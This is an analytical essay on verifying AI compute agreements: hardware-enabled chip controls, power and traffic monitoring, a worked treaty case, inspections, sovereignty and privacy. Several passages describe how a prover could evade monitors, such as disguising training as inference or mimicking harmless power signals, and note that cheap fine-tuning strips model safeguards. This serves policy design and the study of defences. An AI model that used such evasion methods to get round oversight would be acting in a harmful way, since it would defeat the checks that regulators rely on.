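Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, change and run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting publication without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk to places where regulators see less. Organisations turn instead to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules.

The paper cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US authorities shut it down in 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. It also notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with very little computation, even on closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Restricting downloads therefore prevents only one way of obtaining an unsafe model.

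As an alternative, the paper proposes three initial rules for chips with governance features. The chips would log every training run above a threshold. The most capable models would run only as attested copies that nobody can duplicate. Each chip would also have to report its compliance regularly or lose some functions.

The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total risk. The employee survey covers public AI tools in general, so it is weak evidence about downloadable models. The paper accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

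The proposed remedy also has gaps. It would cover data-centre chips, but compressed models already run on consumer computers, and the fine-tuning that removes safeguards would fall below any practical logging threshold. The second rule is hard to reconcile with open publication, because a file that anyone can copy can't be tied to approved chips. To comply, developers would have to release their most capable models in encrypted form. Hardware controls can therefore limit large-scale training and use of a published model, but the last reliable chance to prevent small-scale misuse is before release.

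### Four kinds of work

| Work | Most useful evidence | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the main training run) | Chip-hours, the pattern of power use, replayed segments | Hidden sites, slow runs spread over many places, forged transcripts |
| Fine-tuning | A change in the hash of the weights | Secret copies, and runs too small for compute limits |
| Reinforcement learning | Records of traffic between the chips that write answers and those that update weights | Much of the work looks like inference |
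| Large-scale inference | Re-running sampled answers, attestation, cryptographic proofs | They identify the model but don't show that it is safe |

Fine-tuning a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically takes under 10²³ FLOP, which a hundred H100s could perform in about 29 days at 40% utilisation, so a limit on computation is a poor way to control fine-tuning. A hash check works better, but only on servers the verifier knows about.

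In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing an answer takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training on it takes about six. Inference is therefore a quarter of the computation even if the developer trains on every answer. If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, the share rises to 77%, because writing the answers takes 20 operations for every six spent on training.

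A meter might detect the updates but miss most of the computation. The prover can also generate the answers on one group of chips and train on another, so the first group appears to be doing ordinary inference. No published experiment has tested whether a verifier could detect this. Records of traffic between the groups seem to be the best available evidence, since the answers have to reach the training chips.

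### Ansari's taxonomy

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each received at least one of four readiness ratings: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, and speculative.

Ansari then assessed how well each suits four governance scenarios:

- **Domestic regulation** can rely mostly on cloud records, identity checks on customers, workload classification and licensing.
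- **Agreements between two states** need location checks, attestation, and controls on exports and the supply chain.
- **A treaty with a verification body** needs operation counters, proofs of training, guarantee processors and off-switches, along with physical inspection and controls on chipmaking.
- **Self-regulation** is limited to what companies will adopt voluntarily, such as cloud records and attestation.

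Physical inspection was the only fully deployable mechanism among those a treaty needs most. The counters, proofs of training, guarantee processors and off-switches all required R&D. Ansari therefore advises governments to fund this research and not to pass laws that assume these mechanisms already exist.

Later results have changed parts of the picture. The last column below is a judgement based on those results, not a rating by Ansari.

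| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Later evidence | Reasonable rating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Deployable with cooperation, near-term against evasion | Rahman and Tajdari caught 92% of unfamiliar disguised training on average, but 43% of the hardest kind | Unchanged, but no longer untested |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI | Power patterns can reveal training, but total energy is a weak guide to operations | Near-term for detection, R&D for counting |
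| Workload attestation | R&D, partly because it covered only one GPU | Protection now extends to a rack, but physical attacks can still defeat it | Near-term for firms, R&D for states |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 GPUs | Deployable with cooperation |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Developers have trained large models over slow connections | Same readiness, less useful |
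| Proof of training | R&D | Proofs of inference have advanced much faster than proofs of training | Unchanged |

These changes help domestic regulators more than treaty negotiators. Nobody has yet published a working on-chip counter or off-switch that could withstand a state.

### A worked case: permitting inference and capping training

Suppose two states agree that a site with 100,000 H100s may run unlimited inference on approved models but may not use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train any model. At 40% utilisation, a prover could break the limit with 10,000 of the chips in 29 days, or with about 800 in a year.

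The prover should first divide the site into, say, 95,000 chips for inference only and 5,000 for permitted training. Otherwise the verifier would have to include training in its recordings of declared work, which Kimpson showed can cause the monitor to miss hidden training.

On the inference chips, the verifier can re-run random samples of declared work. The site performs about 10²⁶ FLOP a month, so a forbidden run completed in a month and disguised as inference would make up about a tenth of the records, weighted by computation. Thirty checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If the run were spread over a year, its share of the records would be smaller, but thirty checks every month would add up to almost the same chance of detection. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require ten times as many checks.

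Measuring total energy adds little here. If Kimpson and colleagues' result for one A100 held for this site, even their tightest bound would allow 10²⁵ hidden operations in about 20 days. The verifier has to examine the pattern of power use instead.

#### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each took a person an hour to investigate, about 11,000 people would have to be on duty at all times.

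The true figure could be very different, because the test included so little busy inference. The test's upper limit of 6.3 alarms an hour for a busy chip would mean 630,000 an hour across the site. Alarms would arrive fairly steadily if they were independent across chips, but a shared cause, such as a software update, could set off thousands at once.

A second automatic check would reduce the load, but if it wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a hundred, about 2,700 a day would remain, which is still too many. The second check should also use a different kind of evidence, such as traffic records, because an unusual but legitimate workload could cause the same false alarm in two power tests.

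Pooling evidence across chips helps much more. In Kimpson's test, an idle chip spent at most about 0.1% of its time in alarm, allowing for statistical uncertainty. At that rate, about 100 compliant chips across the site would be in alarm at any moment. Training that broke the cap within a month would keep about 10,000 chips in alarm, and training spread over a year would keep about 800. The verifier could ignore single alarms and investigate when the total rises well above normal. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over a year would be hard to notice because it would keep only about 80 chips in alarm.

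The verifier can also pool evidence over time, using the facility-meter test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. That test has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, so a site that restarted it daily on each of 100 meters would get about one false alarm every ten days.

Harmless work with a regular rhythm could cause more false alarms. On an A100, even the card's own power management produced a regular signal. A verifier could keep a list of known harmless signals, but a prover who knew the list could try to make training resemble one of them.

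#### The combined design

| Subgoal | Main control | Backup | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations are accurate | Random re-runs | Interviews and whistleblowers | Forged training records |
| Declared work complies | Hashes of approved models, chip-hours of each training run | Tests on the verifier's own chips | Whether an approved model is safe |
| No undeclared work on known chips | Pooled power alarms | Traffic records, slow links between groups of chips | Small runs spread over a long time |
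| No hidden chips | A chip register and random counts | Intelligence, suppliers' records, whistleblowers | Chips lost before the register began |

The slow links follow a proposal by Scher and Thiergart. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links and an outside connection just fast enough for the text that inference needs. One such group would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Newer training methods make it easier to combine groups, so this control slows a prover down but isn't enough on its own.

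Traffic records also matter because, without them, the inference chips could generate answers for reinforcement learning on the training chips, and most of the computation would not count toward the cap.

If the verifier finds a violation, it still has to decide whether to blame the cloud company or its customer. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably detect. Failing to report would then count as a sign of complicity.

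### Inspections and undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either at the factory or through declarations and visits, then use cameras and repeated counts to make sure none leave. The narrow chip supply chain makes chips easier to track, while distributed training makes secret data centres harder to find because many small sites can act as one.

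Checking a small random sample of chips can detect a large diversion. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing, a check of 300 registered serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The missing chips would need over nine months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so two such checks a year would probably detect the diversion in time. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors compare buildings with their plans during construction to check for hidden rooms.

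Chips that left before the register began are harder to find. Satellites can miss small sites, and a state could build underground or underwater. But unusual construction requires contractors, and each additional person could become an informant. Baker and colleagues propose giving employees regular private meetings with the verifier, confidential access to some of their employer's declarations and possibly financial rewards. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, and a state could restrict the work to a small, closely watched team.

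Ansari describes a framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues that sets four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. The highest, AAL-4, is meant to detect active deception and combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The worked case needs most of what AAL-4 includes, so two states that signed such an agreement today would have to accept weaker assurance at first.

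### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident hardware

Ansari would accept tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware against a state adversary. Tamper-proof hardware may be unattainable, and waiting for it would delay controls that already help.

But tamper evidence helps only where inspectors can visit, so it can't expose tampering in a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore see a use for tamper-proof chips that refuse to do forbidden work, because a prover couldn't use them for that work even at a hidden site. This stronger protection is worth its cost mainly for chips that may be hidden from inspectors.

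Rival states would also have to trust whoever makes the enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. The paper rejects this approach for the guarantee processor because a hidden flaw could let the maker restrict its rival's chips. Instead, two processors, one from each bloc, could check every output and lock the device if they disagree. This would prevent either bloc from secretly approving forbidden work, but either could stop the chips by making its processor disagree.

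### How long the controls would take to introduce

Inspections, cloud records and whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately if states agreed. Off-chip sensors need more preparation, and precise readings could require millions of them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version of a guarantee processor for existing chips in under two years. In April 2026, Ansari still knew of no working prototype.

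Controls inside new chips would take the longest. Based on the earlier estimate for on-chip metering, a programme that began now would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. A few governments could demand such controls while chipmaking remains concentrated, but Ansari expects that concentration to end between 2032 and 2036, so the controls could arrive too late.

Replacing existing chips would be faster but expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that rules on new chips are worthwhile even if existing ones aren't replaced, and compares them with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals over several years. The comparison is less reassuring for a low training cap, because a small stock of old chips is enough to exceed it.

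### Sovereignty and privacy

The sovereignty objection is that a few chip-producing countries would gain power over everyone else's computing. Ansari notes that the IAEA cannot remotely shut down a member's nuclear facilities. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a study that found only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered GPUs. Countries without their own computing power would depend on controls they had little part in designing.

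One response is to require several states to approve any shutdown, though this still lets outsiders switch off a country's chips. Baker and colleagues offer an alternative in which the prover keeps a small set of chips, known to the verifier, that issue operating licences to all its other chips. The verifier would monitor communication with the licence-issuing chips, so it would know about every licence but could not refuse one. The prover could keep spare licence-issuing chips in secure places in case of sabotage. This design gives up enforcement, which may be reasonable if it gets states to join.

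For poorer countries, *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes funded trials and regional bodies, for example under the African Union, that would check compliance themselves. This would give these countries a role in verification but not in making the chips.

The privacy objection is that records of who uses computing power, and for what, could harm companies and their customers by exposing trade secrets or helping a government suppress critics and favour particular firms. Ansari also notes that moving records across borders may conflict with data protection law. Surveillance powers tend to spread to new purposes, so a promise to use the records only for AI safety is weak protection.

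Limiting checks to very large clusters would exempt most users. A test can also be designed to return only a pass or fail, so the verifier learns little else. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds institutional safeguards, including public logs of every enforcement action, independent audits and rules that expire unless governments renew them.

These measures reduce the conflict but can't remove it. A verifier with less information will miss more violations, and Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible. Negotiators therefore have to decide how large a violation they are willing to miss. The designer needs the same figure in step 3.
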